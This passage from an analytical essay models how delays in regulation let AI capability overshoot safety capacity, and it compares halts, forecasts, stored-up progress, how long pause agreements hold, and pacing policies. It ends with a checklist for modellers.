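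Capability growth before the halt equals the growth rate times the delay, so errors in the two compound. If capability grew by 3 doublings a year instead of 2, and the delay were 2 years instead of 1.5, capability would grow by 6 doublings before the halt instead of 3. A trigger set 3 doublings below D would then let capability overshoot D by 3 doublings. The trigger should therefore be set far enough below D to allow for the worst plausible combination of growth rate and delay.

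Danger may also depend on how long an overshoot lasts. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, studied systems with a tipping point, a threshold beyond which feedback carries the system into a different state. They found that a system can cross its threshold and still recover if

d·R·T² ≤ 16

where R is the largest excess over the threshold, T is the time spent above it, and d is larger for systems that react faster. Their example is a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon, which shuts down if the region reflects too much sunlight. Reflectivity is now about 0.47 and the threshold is about 0.53. When reflectivity briefly exceeded the threshold by 0.02, the simulated monsoon recovered. When it exceeded the threshold by 0.03 for about a fifth longer, the monsoon shut down.

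In the worked model, the peak and the time above the limit are both proportional to the delay, so R·T² is proportional to the cube of the delay, and halving the delay would cut it to an eighth. This is only a rough guide, because the law covers small, slow overshoots with a smooth peak, and the gap in the model has a sharp peak. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar criterion for one system that drives another, which also depends on how strongly the two are linked and how much their speeds differ.

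A third possibility is a catastrophe that can happen at any time while the gap is positive. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make this assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their model has almost the same gap, measured as how far the leading firm's capability is above a steadily rising safety threshold. The risk rises with the gap and continues during a pause until the threshold catches up. If each doubling of the gap adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk, the basic cycle carries an average risk of 1 percent a year. Halving the delay halves that average, but no trigger at or above zero eliminates the risk.

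### Halting on a forecast

A regulator that knows the growth rates can estimate today's gap by adding (a − s)τ = 3 doublings to the old reading. It then halts growth when the old reading is −3, just as capability reaches the limit, so capability does not overshoot.

The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed growth rate. If the regulator expects capability to grow by 2 doublings a year when the true rate is 3, it adds only 1.5 doublings to the old reading and halts growth when the real gap is already 1.5 doublings. This is half the overshoot of a regulator with no forecast, so even a poor forecast helps. If the regulator also counts the halts it has already ordered, later swings shrink and the gap settles at about half a doubling. A regulator that expects 4 doublings a year halts growth 1.5 doublings too early, so developers lose nine months of progress at full speed relative to safety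 capacity.

Errors in the reading do less harm here than in the earlier forecasts, where they grew along with the problem. The gap is measured in doublings, so a reading half a doubling too low leads to half a doubling of overshoot, whatever the delay.

The growth rate is hard to know when it matters most. If AI systems start to speed up AI research, a forecast based on last year's growth will be too low. The regulator can reduce this problem by assuming the fastest growth it cannot rule out, but it will then halt too early if growth turns out to be slower.

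### Progress stored up during a halt

In the model so far, capability has resumed from where it stopped. But chips can improve during a halt, and researchers can develop ideas they are not yet allowed to use. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a hypothetical five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train systems with far more computing power than before, and capability may jump. AI Impacts looked for examples of such jumps in other technologies and found none. This is some reassurance, but not much if no other technology has gone through a comparable ban.

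The size of the jump depends on whether capability resumes growing at its old rate or returns to the level it would have reached without the halt. *Cruxes for overhang* places the answer between these two cases but gives no figure. In the worked model, let f be the share of the missed progress that developers store up. A 4.5-year halt prevents 13.5 doublings, so capability jumps by 13.5f doublings when the halt ends. The regulator again takes 1.5 years to react.

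| Share stored | Jump after the first halt | Next peak in the gap | Later peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 doublings | 3.0 doublings | Stay at 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 4.2 | Rise towards 6.0 |
| 25% | 3.4 | 4.9 | Rise towards 10.5 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 8.3 | Rise without limit |

A small jump doesn't change the peak, because safety capacity is far enough ahead by the end of the halt to absorb it. A larger jump raises the peak, which requires a longer halt and so stores up more progress. This becomes a runaway process if f is at least s/a, or one-third, because hidden progress then grows at least as fast as safety capacity. The halt then appears to close the gap, but the real gap, including what developers could release at once, stays the same or widens.

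The remedy is to control the restart as well as the halt. A regulator could let growth resume at 1 doubling a year instead of 3, or limit how much computing power developers can use at first. It should also measure chips and research methods during the halt, since the capability of released systems does not reflect the progress that builds up in that time.

### Keeping a long halt in place

The worked model also assumes that everyone obeys a halt of 4.5 years. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long two rival countries would keep such an agreement voluntarily. In the paper's example, one country is six months behind the other and would need 12 months to catch up if only the leader stopped. Computing power keeps growing while both are stopped, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country could advance by secretly resuming development. After 24 months, the follower could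 catch up with the paused leader in 5.7 months.

This leaves less time to discover the cheating and respond, so monitoring has to be better and costs more. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Both are well short of the 54 months that a halt lasts in the worked model. The two figures depend on assumed benefits and costs for each country, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact times.

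Fudenberg and Koh find a similar problem between two firms that restrain themselves without a regulator. If the firms see each other's progress only after a delay, one can race during the delay and build a lasting lead. The lead equals the delay multiplied by the difference between full speed and the pace of safety, the same product that sets the peak in the worked model. Restraint fails at any delay if the risk of disaster is low, and can survive any delay if the risk is high enough. In between, it lasts only if the delay is short, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators track progress inside the firms.

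They also find that firms with equal capability will wait for safety to catch up only if they are not too far above the threshold. Farther above it, waiting would lose them so much profit and expose them to so much risk that they prefer to race. If a regulator acts late, developers who would have accepted a short pause may therefore resist a long one.

### A pacing model without an observation delay

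*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a more detailed way of slowing AI. There, a laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety capacity depends on how much safety research the laboratory does and how productive that research is, whereas in the worked model it simply rises with time.

In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to let no milestone arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The numbers come largely from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Without regulation, the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan treats these figures as a scenario, not as estimates,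 and notes that other forecasts give much lower risks.

The regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. Without any safety research, the final system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the laboratory has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. With all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures). The deadline allows 30 months, and 17.2 is about 57 percent of 30.

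Gan then designs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69 percent of the assumed productivity, the policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

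This policy also avoids the rebound that follows a pause. If the laboratory instead paused for 12 months at the start and then returned to its usual share of research, it would finish only 5.2 months late, because it would have more computing power when it resumed. The faster progress after the pause could be dangerous if it gave people less time to test each new system.

Gan's model produces no oscillation. Capability and safety knowledge never fall, and the laboratory slows down as soon as the risk reaches the ceiling. Gan acknowledges that the measurement of risk is idealised. Adding a delay changes the picture considerably. Without regulation, the risk passes the ceiling after 13.1 months, and Gan's formulas then give the following results for a regulator that halts development late:

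| Delay after passing the ceiling | Monthly risk just before the halt |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.2 times the ceiling |
| 3 months | 3.8 times |
| 4 months | 8.1 times |
| 5 months | Development has already finished |

A halt would remove only the half of this risk that comes from training more powerful systems. The other half comes from systems that already exist. After a four-month delay, the laboratory would need more than seven months of intensive safety research to bring the remaining risk below the ceiling. That wait alone would carry a 56 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 46 percent for finishing at full speed.

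In this model, a late halt can therefore be worse than no halt. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all danger ends once the final system arrives, because finishing quickly reduces the time at risk only if that is true. Gan's reason for the assumption is that an expert-level system still under human control could help make its successors safe. If the final system remained dangerous, the case for halting late would be much stronger.

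The case for pausing early depends less on such details. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research capacity moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent if the laboratory then follows its original path. Waiting adds little risk because existing systems are not yet very dangerous, and what researchers learn during the pause makes all later development safer. If better AI makes safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to pause is about month 9. Even then, pausing at once lowers the risk nearly as much.

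Slowing development is useful only if safety research is productive enough during the delay. When Gan cuts the productivity of safety research to a quarter and keeps the unregulated risk at 75 percent, the ceiling delays development by 52 months. This raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because the monthly risk, though lower, lasts for many more months.

### A checklist for modellers

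These models give different results mostly because they differ in a few features. Anyone who builds another model of late AI regulation should settle five questions first.

1. **Which quantity does the regulator control?** A limit on computing power for training leaves developers free to improve the software around existing systems, so capability in use can keep rising. The choice also determines what remains uncertain. If a rule fixes how a laboratory divides its computing power, Gan can predict the dates of progress but not the risk. If a rule fixes the risk, the dates become uncertain.

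2. **Can that quantity fall?** Suppose that during each halt in the worked model, companies also had to withdraw systems, which reduced capability in use by 2 doublings a year. Halts would last 2.5 years instead of 4.5, but the gap would fall to −4.5 doublings instead of −1.5. Developers could quickly restore the withdrawn systems, so the model would need separate stocks for capability in use and capability that developers know how to build.

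3. **What shape does the delay have?** Replace the fixed delay in the worked model with a regulator that gradually updates its estimate of the gap, with the same average delay. After a long steady rise, the first peak is still 3 doublings, but the second is just under 1 and the swings die away. The choice of delay therefore matters a great deal for lasting oscillation and hardly at all for the first overshoot.

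4. **What form does the response take?** Besides halts and proportional responses, a regulator could set a permanent speed limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator that does not know how people will learn about a technology's dangers, whether by using it more widely or by waiting. They show that a limit on growth per unit of time, adjusted as people learn, gives the best guarantee in the worst case. In the worked model, a limit of 1 doubling a year would keep the gap constant without anyone measuring it. But if safety capacity really grew by only 0.8 doublings a year, the gap would widen by 2 doublings in a decade, so the limit would still need occasional correction.

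5. **What ends the run?** The model can stop at a particular gap, at a random time that depends on the gap, or after an overshoot that is both large and long. It should report results that fit the choice. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring and regulating AI risk, tracks how long detection takes, how long containment takes, and the total exposure above a threshold. Average results over many cycles are suitable only if society can survive each peak. If catastrophe occurs at a gap of 2.5 doublings, the basic cycle ends after 15 months, three months before the first halt.
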